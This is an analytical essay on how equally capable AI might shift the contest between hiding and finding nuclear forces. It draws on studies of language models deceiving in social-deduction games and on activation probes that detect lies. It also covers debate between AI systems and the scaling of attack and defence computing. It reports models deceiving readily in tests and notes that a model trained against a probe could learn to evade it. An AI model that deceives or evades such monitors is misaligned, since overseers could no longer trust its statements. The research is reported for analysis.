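The villager also gets help that a military finder rarely has, because one player, the detective, knows the truth and tries to tell it. Better models can be better at telling it. GPT-5 Mini's detectives revealed what they knew in the first round of 99.8% of their games, while Llama 3.1 8B's never revealed their role in 69.9% of theirs. Part of the improvement in the table may therefore come from clearer testimony by detectives rather than better lie detection by villagers.

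### What the stronger deceivers are better at

An impostor may win more games without lying better. *WOLF* (2025) points out that earlier studies mostly counted wins and eliminations, without recording which statements were lies and which of those lies the other players caught. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) examined what models said in 1,100 games of *Among Us*. The impostors mostly equivocated instead of telling outright lies, and their deception rarely helped them win.

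*Lies We Can See* (2026) cites an experiment by Aidan O'Gara with a similar game, *Hoodwinked*. Stronger models deceived better in that game mainly by arguing more persuasively, and much less by acting differently. This skill would be of limited use to a hidden missile force, because a finder that relies on sonar doesn't have to listen to the hider's arguments, and two fully rational opponents in a zero-sum game ignore cheap talk. *Lies We Can See* moves *Among Us* into a three-dimensional world where players can also deceive through their actions, which is closer to setting up a decoy launcher.

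A model's results also depend on how readily it deceives. *Four Bridges* (2026) tested this in a game where one player knows that a certain room is deadly and the others don't. GPT-5.6 Terra behaved deceptively in 6% of the runs in which it knew about the room, while Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.6 did so in all of theirs. The rates varied widely even among models from the same company. A model could therefore do badly as an impostor because its training discouraged deception, and a state that wanted an AI system to plan concealment would try to undo that effect.

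*Hidden in Plain Text* (Kao, 2026) used a fixed detector, GPT-4-Turbo, which read transcripts of Mafia games without the players' roles. It identified the mafia less accurately when the players were language models than when they were people, and Kao concludes that the models deceive more effectively. But because the detector never improved, the experiment can only show what happens when one side becomes more capable than the other. It provides little evidence about what happens when the two sides are equally capable.

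### Reading a model's internal activations

A language model computes millions of intermediate numbers, called activations, to produce each word. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to recognise deception from the activations of one model, Phi-4. Some of the training examples were unrelated to *Among Us* and came from instructions to be honest or dishonest. The probes still separated deceptive from honest play in the game with an AUROC above 0.95. A detector that can read activations might keep up with deceivers whose words have become very convincing.

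A detector with a high AUROC can still perform poorly when false alarms have to be rare. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for false statements had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the deceptive cases when false alarms were allowed on 2% of ordinary turns, and 18.9% when they were allowed on 1%. The deceptive model was Gemini, but the probe read the activations of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed Gemini's transcripts, so an outsider with only the transcripts could do the same.

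A probe may also learn to recognise when a model is playing the impostor, whether or not it is lying. The *Among Us* test set in *Telling FIBS* (2026) helps to distinguish detecting the role from detecting lies. A quarter of its 6,464 statements are lies told by crewmates, which a probe that recognised only the impostor role would miss. Crewmates rarely lie, so the researchers got these statements by instructing models to assert a particular falsehood.

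The hider could try to keep its activations from revealing that it is hiding something. *Rift* (2026) had models invent their own lies in a bluffing game, and a measure computed from their activations was higher for every lie than for a truthful answer about the same facts. Telling the models to act natural and avoid suspicion didn't make their lies harder to detect. But a real finder wouldn't have the truthful answer for comparison. The models were also only instructed to avoid suspicion, and a model trained against the measure might learn to evade it, much as the camouflage generators learned to fool their detectors.

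Hidden military forces offer no such inside view. A launcher has no activations. The finder could read the activations of the AI system that plans the launcher's movements, but only by stealing a copy of that system or breaking into the computers that run it. A finder that did either would probably learn more by reading the plans.

### Debate over a false answer

In a debate, two equally able models argue for opposite answers, one of which is false, and a judge chooses between them. Khan and colleagues, in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), used questions about stories that the debaters could read but the judges couldn't. The debaters could quote from the story, and a program marked which quotations were genuine.

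Debates run by Khan and colleagues raised the accuracy of language-model judges from 48% to 76%, and of human judges from 60% to 88%. When the debaters were made more persuasive, the judges became more accurate. The extra skill apparently helped the side with the true answer more, perhaps because the story being debated usually contains more genuine quotations that support that answer.

Engels and colleagues later compared judges of different strengths. On a set of factual questions, stronger judges did better, while more capable debaters were rated about the same as less capable ones. The patterns were similar on two other sets of questions, but on a fourth neither the judges nor the debaters improved much.

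A false argument might still take too long to refute, a problem that Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described in 2020. Suppose a dishonest debater supports a false answer with 1,000 calculations that each take an hour to check, and one of them contains an error. An honest debater who knows that the answer is wrong would still need about 500 hours on average to find the error. It could tell the judge that there is an error somewhere, but a dishonest debater could say the same about a correct argument of that length. If both debaters become ten times faster, the dishonest one can make its argument ten times longer, so finding the error would take just as long.

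Debates about a story that the debaters can read in full hardly test this worry. In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a form of debate that would let an honest debater win with about as much computation as its opponent. Their proof requires that small errors in judging individual steps don't change the overall answer, and nobody knows how many real arguments meet that condition.

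A finder could have two AI systems debate whether an object in a satellite picture is a launcher or a decoy. The two systems might notice details that a single analyst would miss. But unlike the debaters with the story, neither would know the answer, and they couldn't get any information from the picture that the camera hadn't recorded.

### Computing power for attack and defence

Howe and colleagues, in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), compared attackers, who look for inputs that make a language model fail, with defenders, who train the model to resist such inputs. They argue that an experiment with fixed amounts of computing power can be misleading, because giving either side more could change the outcome a great deal.

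Attackers succeeded more often when they used more computing power, including against models with defensive training. In every model Howe and colleagues studied, attackers gained an advantage when both sides increased their computing by the same factor. For example, attackers might need only five times as much computing to cancel out a tenfold increase in defensive training. Larger models needed fewer examples to learn to resist attacks, although the training took more computing overall. The researchers think that larger models with defensive training might give defenders the advantage in the long run.

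In the contest over recognition models, the attacker is the hider, so the measured trend favours hiders, while the longer-term forecast favours finders. But these attackers, like those in the Go experiments, could test their inputs and see the results, which a hider can rarely do.

### When more investment on both sides changes the leader

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of cyberattacks, both sides search the same software for flaws, and the defenders repair those they find. An attacker therefore needs a flaw that the defenders have missed. In this model, growing investment first favours the attacker and then the defender.

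A simplified version makes the pattern visible. Suppose a program has ten flaws, and each side has an independent chance q of finding each one. The attacker finds at least one usable flaw with chance

1 − (1 − q(1 − q))^10

This rises from 9% when q is 1% to 61% when q is 10% and 94% when q is 50%. It then falls to 61% when q is 90% and 9% when q is 99%. The defenders have missed most of the flaws the attacker finds when both sides search only a little, but have repaired nearly everything when both search very thoroughly.

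In Garfinkel and Dafoe's other example, ground invasions, the balance reverses because a defender with enough troops can eventually cover the whole front. According to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Garfinkel and Dafoe's results varied a lot between military cases, and missiles probably favour the attacker. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) adds that the defender's eventual advantage depends on defenders making the investment, which many companies may not do.

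The same argument can be tried on a hidden launcher by replacing flaws with traces. The hider looks for traces that could give the launcher away and removes them, while the finder looks for any that are left. If the hider can remove every trace it finds, the figures are the same as for software. But suppose it can't remove one of the ten, perhaps because a working engine always gives off some heat:

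| Chance that each side finds a given trace | Finder's success if all ten are removable | Finder's success if one isn't |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 61% | 61% |
| 50% | 94% | 96% |
| 90% | 61% | 96% |
| 99% | 9% | 99% |

A single permanent trace is enough to reverse the result at the highest level if the finder can detect it from far enough away. The hider can safely ignore a trace that is too faint or that ordinary lorries also leave. Speed also matters, since a navy can't replace a noisy submarine as quickly as a software company can release a patch.

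The finder could also be the side that reaches saturation. If it can search all 100 shelters before the launcher moves, no shelter is safe, however unpredictably the hider chooses. But the finder would have to build enough sensors to do this, and the hider might build more shelters in the meantime. Garfinkel and Dafoe's argument therefore applies here too, but either side can benefit, depending on whether the hider runs out of traces to remove before the finder runs out of places to search.

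### Who could learn, and from what

The experiments differ in what each side knew and how it could learn:

| Experiment | Did the two sides adapt to each other? | Who knew the truth during play? | Who gained as models improved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide-and-seek (Baker and colleagues) | Yes, over hundreds of millions of games | Both sides received a true score | Each side in turn |
| *Among Us* (Golechha and Garriga-Alonso) | Only within a game | Impostors | Deceivers |
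| *The Traitors* (Curvo) | Only within a game | Traitors | Possibly deceivers |
| Mafia (Engels and colleagues) | Only within a game | Mafioso | Detectors |
| Mini-Mafia (Costa and Vicente) | Only within a game | Mafioso and detective | Mostly detectors |
| Debate (Khan and colleagues) | Debaters answered each other | Both debaters | Judges |
| Computing power (Howe and colleagues) | Yes, through training | Attackers could see whether they succeeded | Attackers, perhaps defenders later |

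Detectors did well in Mini-Mafia and in debate, where someone who knew the truth argued for it. A spy could do this for a military finder, but the finder can't count on having one. The results conflict for games without a truthful witness. Deceivers gained more in *Among Us* and perhaps in *The Traitors*, while detectors gained more in the version of Mafia that Engels and colleagues used.

Even those games gave the detectors more feedback than a military finder would get. In *The Traitors*, the others learn a player's role as soon as they eliminate that player. In Mafia with a single mafioso, the villagers know they eliminated the wrong player if the game continues. A state that mistakes a decoy for a launcher may not find out unless it attacks. Practising on its own forces only partly makes up for this, because a method that works on them may fail against a rival that hides differently.

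## Hidden nuclear forces when rivals have equal AI

Nobody can rehearse a disarming strike against a real rival, so strategists argue about it from theory, history and what they know of the technology. Much of their disagreement over AI arises because some assume one state's AI is far ahead of its rivals', while others expect each side to answer the other's moves with tools of similar quality.

### The case for the finder

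Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in 2017 that better sensors and more accurate missiles were making retaliatory forces easier to destroy. Accuracy mainly threatens silos, which can't move. As silos become easier to destroy, a state has to rely more on weapons it can hide. Rose Gottemoeller, a former deputy secretary general of NATO, warned in 2021 that new sensing technology would make hidden weapons vulnerable too. Neither argument depends on one side having better AI. But Lieber and Press's example of a hunt for mobile launchers was the United States against North Korea, a much weaker country.

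Leopold Aschenbrenner went further in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He wrote that superintelligence could locate even the quietest submarines with better sensor networks, and that swarms of tiny drones could sabotage nuclear forces on the ground. He was describing what a state could do if it got superintelligence a year or more before its rivals.

Pimpale (2026) makes the most detailed case for the finder in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*. He thinks that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper to develop and build. A state could then afford a large fleet of radar satellites to look for submarine wakes and mobile launchers. Laser satellites could detect submarines down to 200 metres in clear weather, and underwater drones would then follow each one.

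His argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which is how much one side must spend to cancel out what the other spends. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, the defender is at a disadvantage. If AI cuts the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while the rival still pays $1 million for each missile, the advantage shifts to the defender. But if both sides have the AI and all their costs fall tenfold, an interceptor costs $1 million, a missile costs $100,000, and the ratio is ten to one again. In the longer post, which he wrote as pimpale, he assumes that either the United States or China is significantly ahead, and he accepts that a smaller lead would make a disarming strike harder.

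Equal AI would change some cost ratios, though, because it would save more on some products than on others. Suppose a radar satellite and a tunnel for launchers each cost $10 million, and intellectual work makes up 80% of the satellite's cost but only 30% of the tunnel's. If AI removes 90% of the cost of intellectual work, the satellite falls to $2.8 million and the tunnel only to $7.3 million, which favors the finder.

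The actual savings are hard to predict. Pimpale examined the accounts of two rocket companies and found that research and administration make up roughly 50% to 70% of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. For a tenfold reduction, AI would also have to make manufacturing and parts much cheaper. Pimpale thinks this is possible, because a device that measures which way a satellite is pointing can cost over $100,000 but contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of components.

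### The case for the hider

In his book on fog-of-war machines, Edward Geist explains why he expects AI to produce a "deception-dominant" world. Geist and Blumenthal quote an older study which found that, all else being equal, deceivers have the advantage because they know the truth and can count on the enemy to look for signs of it. The study's condition, "all else being equal", is close to the case where rivals have equal AI.

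Burdette and six co-authors, including Geist, are more cautious in their RAND report of January 2026. They expect AI to help finders by quickly combining data from many sensors, but think hiders can stay competitive if they invest in new kinds of deception. They advise the United States to plan for adversaries who adapt, and warn against relying on an unassailable lead in AI. Their assessment is therefore much closer to parity than Pimpale's. According to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, the report's fog-of-war machines would also move troops when no satellite is overhead and reveal real forces when that would add to the confusion.

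The RAND report is about warfare in general, where partial success is often enough. An army gains a lot by hiding half its tanks, and its enemy gains a lot by finding the other half. In a disarming strike, however, the attacker has to find all of the other side's nuclear forces.

Fetter and Sankaran focus on nuclear forces and look 10 to 20 years ahead. They point out that satellite cameras need daylight and a fairly clear sky, conditions that occur together over land only about 30% of the time. According to hourly weather records for 2021, two American submarine bases and two bomber bases were all visible at once for less than 1% of the year.

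Radar satellites work at night and through cloud, but they have been very expensive. Fetter and Sankaran cite a 2007 Congressional Budget Office study implying that watching an area 75% of the time at a resolution of one metre would take 88 large radar satellites at about $1 billion each. Small radar satellites now cost $5 million to $10 million, but each covers only about a hundredth of the area, so a hundred of them would cost $500 million to $1 billion and cover about as much as one large satellite. Their main advantage is that hundreds of satellites in different orbits leave shorter gaps between observations.

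Even constant radar coverage may not identify a launcher. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a mobile missile whose launcher looked exactly like an ordinary articulated lorry and weighed about the same. Hundreds of thousands of such lorries were on Soviet roads, and Fetter and Sankaran conclude that no one could have picked out the ones with missiles, even in the sharpest satellite pictures. They add that a state could cheaply deploy hundreds of decoy transmitters for every real one.

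A finder with enough satellites doesn't need to recognise a launcher disguised as a lorry if it can watch the garrison gate and follow every vehicle that comes out. The hider then needs somewhere out of sight to mix up its vehicles, such as a tunnel. Pimpale concedes in the longer post that defenders can build tunnels and decoys relatively quickly.

A submarine can counter the laser satellites by diving. If clear seawater absorbs half of the light every 20 metres, moving from 100 to 200 metres down adds 200 metres to the round trip and makes the reflection about 1,000 times weaker. AI can help improve the laser and the detector, but each further 100 metres of depth would require another thousandfold improvement. The submarine can also stay under cloud. Fetter and Sankaran calculate that a slow, deep submarine raises no waves that the radar satellites could detect, however many there are.

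Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, also think the hider has the advantage. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy said that states could jam sensors or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. He expects submarine detection to remain probabilistic, and cites Stefanick's view that submarines will stay reliable retaliatory forces for at least 20 years. But he and Lalwani mostly assume that a rival has time to respond, and Lalwani said that a very fast AI takeoff could change their assessment.

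### Having to find everything

If all 12 planned Columbia-class submarines are at sea and a finder has an independent 90% chance of locating each one, it has only a 28% chance of locating all 12 (0.9^12). To have a 90% chance of locating them all, it would need a 99.1% chance of locating each. Winter-Levy notes that a single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker who misses one could still suffer terrible damage.

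But the submarines share a design, so the chances of locating each one may not be independent. The table compares three cases, all with a 90% chance of locating any particular submarine.

| Submarines at sea | Independent chances | Partly shared | Fully shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73% | 75% | 90% |
| 12 | 28% | 48% | 90% |
| 36 | 2% | 35% | 90% |

In the partly shared case, a new sensing method is equally likely to work well or badly. The finder has a 99% chance of locating each submarine if it works well and an 81% chance if it works badly. In the fully shared case, the method has a 90% chance of exposing every submarine and a 10% chance of exposing none.

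Tripling the fleet from 12 to 36 submarines almost eliminates the danger if each submarine's chance of being found is independent of the others', but doesn't reduce it at all if they all share one weakness. A navy can't tell which of the three columns describes its fleet from the average number found, because the finder locates 10.8 of 12 submarines on average in all of them.

If a failed strike brings damage of 100 and the attempt itself brings a loss of 1, the formula for when a disarming strike is worthwhile requires an attacker facing 12 submarines to gain more than 258 when the chances are independent, but only about 12 when they are fully shared.

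A hider that fears a shared weakness should therefore diversify its forces. If the finder needs a second discovery to locate mobile launchers, and it also has a 90% chance of working, the chance of locating everything falls from 90% to 81%. This gain is modest, but adding more submarines of the same kind would not achieve it. The gain would disappear if one method exposed both submarines and launchers, as Pimpale hopes his radar satellites would.

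The number of hidden weapons also depends on when the attack comes. In peacetime, according to Pimpale, Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrisons, and most countries have only a fraction of their missile submarines at sea. A surprise attacker might have to find only a handful. Britain relies entirely on submarines and may have just one on patrol, so an attacker with a 90% chance of finding each submarine would have a 90% chance of finding the whole hidden force. Sending more submarines to sea lowers that chance, but a country can't keep its entire fleet there for long.

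An attacker that has found a submarine must still hit it before it moves too far away. Suppose a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive and the submarine may be moving at up to 20 knots in any direction. By the time the missile arrives, the submarine could be anywhere within an area of about 1,080 square kilometres. If a warhead destroys any submarine within 3 kilometres, covering that area takes at least 38 warheads, or more than 450 for 12 submarines. According to *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay on AI and deterrence, this is an especially severe problem for China, which has about 600 warheads in all. If the missile takes only 10 minutes, however, the attacker needs about four warheads per submarine. Drones that followed the submarine and sent updates to the missile in flight would reduce this number further.

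The attacker might also try to shoot down whatever the survivors launch. According to pimpale, the United States has 44 interceptors that each work about 55% of the time. If each one aimed at a different warhead, they would stop about 24 of the 200 from a single submarine. He imagines a future system with about 100,000 interceptors in space. As such a defence improves, the attacker can risk missing more submarines, so the other side must keep more weapons hidden.

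### Equal AI, unequal forces

Two states with the same AI system could still face very different problems. Winter-Levy points out that Soviet submarines had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic, while American ones could sail straight into two oceans. Russian and Chinese submarines generally operate closer to home, where friendly sensors can help protect them and an American sensor network would be exposed to sabotage. American voters would probably not accept nuclear missiles on their highways, so the United States has no mobile launchers to fall back on if its submarines become easy to find.

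The two sides also need different amounts of time to build their systems. pimpale invokes Amdahl's law, under which speeding up one part of a process can't save more time than that part takes. Suppose a quieter submarine needs six years of design and four years of construction and testing, while a new sensor network needs four years of design and one of construction. If AI makes design ten times faster for both sides, the submarine takes 4.6 years and the sensor network takes 1.4.

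If both projects start on the same day, the new sensors enter service 3.2 years before the quieter submarine, compared with five years without AI. The shorter gap helps the hider, but AI also lets the finder build about three generations of sensors, rather than two, in the time it takes to produce one submarine. Differences in construction time matter more as intelligence increases, because construction takes up more of the total time.

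The hider may also start late if the finder develops its sensors in secret. The hider then doesn't begin its new submarine until it learns about the sensors, and it could be exposed for the full 4.6 years unless decoys or a change of tactics can help sooner.

Equally capable researchers won't necessarily discover the same things, so one side may find a sensing method that the other has missed, as with the software flaws. If the method requires thousands of new satellites, the finder would have a hard time concealing it. But a better way of analysing data from existing sensors leaves almost no outward sign. The hider can protect against this by giving those sensors very little to record.

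An attacker might prefer to build openly. According to pimpale, secrecy gives the rival less chance to develop countermeasures, but one successful spy could ruin the plan, and the attacker gains nothing unless it starts a nuclear war. An open build-up might persuade the rival to give in without a fight, but it also gives the rival time to prepare. He concedes that maintaining the ability to retaliate tends to be much easier than maintaining a defence against retaliation. He still thinks the attacker could win, because its stronger AI would let it respond to each countermeasure faster than the defender could invent the next, and he estimates that the attacker would need two to five years. If both sides have equal AI, the attacker loses that advantage in speed, while the defender still has the easier task of preserving its ability to retaliate.

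### A deterrent that buys time

The central argument of *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* is that an attacker who can't be sure of success will wait, which gives the hider time to build decoys, camouflage and new kinds of weapons. These make the attacker less sure, so it waits longer. The cycle continues until AI stops producing new military technology so quickly. The essay illustrates the danger of a sudden lead with an imaginary 1950s in which the United States gets modern intercontinental missiles while the Soviet Union still relies on bombers. In reality, each improvement arrived slowly enough for the other side to adjust.

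The time helps only a state that can use it. In the essay's assessment, access to comparable AI matters more than the size of the arsenal. The United States probably couldn't overcome China's deterrent, even if it won the race to advanced AI, because China has its own AI industry. Russia has far more warheads than China but almost no ability to compete in AI. According to the essay, its deterrent is likely to become obsolete eventually unless a country such as China supplies it with chips and advanced models. Smaller nuclear powers are in an even weaker position.

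These are one writer's judgements, and the cycle has a weak point because the hider has to stay hidden in every round. If each year carried a 2% chance of a brief period in which the finder could locate everything, the chance of at least one such period over 20 years would be 33%, even if the two sides were equal on average. Winter-Levy accepts that such periods may occur, as one did when the US Navy became good at tracking Soviet submarines.

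That window didn't lead to war. According to pimpale, a secret 1983 American study found that, under generous assumptions, new missiles might also be able to destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos. Many American officials believed they were close to being able to disarm the Soviet Union, but the study's assumptions might have been wrong.

A commenter on the essay argued that a state run by AI might accept damage that would deter a human government, because AI systems can be dispersed and restored from backups. Submarines would then deter less, even if they were just as well hidden. For 12 submarines with independent chances of surviving a strike, reducing the damage from a failed strike from 100 to 10 lowers the gain needed to justify an attack from 258 to 29.

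### What each side believes

Leaders act on how well hidden they believe a nuclear force is, and that belief may be mistaken. Lalwani imagines telling the president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. She asks whether he would accept this or wonder if the system could be wrong.

Even a little doubt about the system's estimate can make a strike much harder to justify. Suppose the system estimates a 99% chance that a strike would succeed, but the president thinks there is a 20% chance that China has fooled it and the strike would fail. The overall chance of success is then about 79%. With the same costs as before, the gain needed to justify the strike rises from 2 to about 28.

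The finder can try to remove the doubt by tracking a submarine for a whole patrol, then comparing the system's estimate of its position with its actual position when it returns to port. To be 95% confident that the system has at least the 99.1% reliability needed against 12 submarines, the finder would need about 340 successful checks in a row. If each submarine makes three patrols a year, that takes more than nine years. A more intelligent finder could learn more from each patrol, but it couldn't make the submarines return more often.

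Even a perfect record of finding the rival's forces would cover only peacetime. Fetter and Sankaran note that a state may never use its full set of countermeasures in an exercise. In a long conventional war, the finder could learn from its mistakes and adapt, but it is unlikely to get that chance in the days before a nuclear war. The finder could simulate countermeasures it hasn't seen, and superintelligence would improve those simulations, but the hider's equally capable AI would be designing countermeasures that the simulations had left out.

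According to Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target*, the US military nearly boarded a Chinese commercial ship after an AI system led analysts to believe the ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran. Deliberate interference could make such systems harder to trust. RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026) examines how attacks on military AI could affect credibility and strategic stability.

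A hider that wants to deter an attack is much safer if the finder knows it can't tell real submarines from decoys than if the decoys fool it. If the finder has located only eight of 12 submarines but decoys convince it that it has found them all, it may attack. The other four submarines would survive and could retaliate, but deterrence would have failed.

Parity also helps the hider judge its own safety, because it can use its own AI to hunt its own submarines. If its best system can't find them with the sensors the rival is likely to have, an equally good rival system probably can't either. When the rival has much better AI, the same test proves very little. In both cases, the hider can't test itself against a sensing method it hasn't thought of.

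A hider that loses confidence may send its launchers and submarines out of their bases. This makes them harder to find, but Fetter and Sankaran warn that satellites could detect the preparations. A rival that expects war may then strike before the weapons leave.

The hider may also plan to launch its missiles as soon as it detects an attack. pimpale estimates that missiles from submarines near the coast could arrive in under 10 minutes, while leaders would need at least 15 to assess the attack and order a response. Launching this quickly means relying on warning systems that have given several false alarms. If there were a 1% chance each year of a false alarm convincing enough to trigger a launch, the chance over 30 years would be 26%. The hider would run this risk even if its submarines were perfectly safe.

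A government may delegate the decision to launch to officers or machines, either to save time or to make sure that somebody can still give the order. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to make retaliation possible even if an attack killed its leaders. Michael Horowitz, Paul Scharre and Alexander Velez-Green argued in 2019 that countries are more likely to use risky forms of automation when they fear losing their ability to strike back. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* recounts that the United States and China have agreed that AI should never make the decision to use nuclear weapons, but this agreement doesn't prevent either country from delegating the decision to more people.

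Some of the same technology could restore the hider's confidence. Fetter and Sankaran describe how thousands of small satellites in low orbits could carry orders and warn of attacks. Destroying a few would make little difference, and the owner could quickly launch replacements. A government that trusts its communications to survive has less reason to fire its nuclear weapons early.

Pimpale thinks that expecting a breakthrough could lead states to expand their arsenals and rely more on early launch, even before anyone has built the satellites. He suggests treaties that cap satellite fleets, interceptors or the computing power used for military research. He doubts that a country with a large lead would sign one, because arms control has worked only when both sides gave something up. Equal rivals would each have something to give up. They could count each other's satellites and interceptors,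 but neither could easily check what software the other was running on its old sonar recordings.
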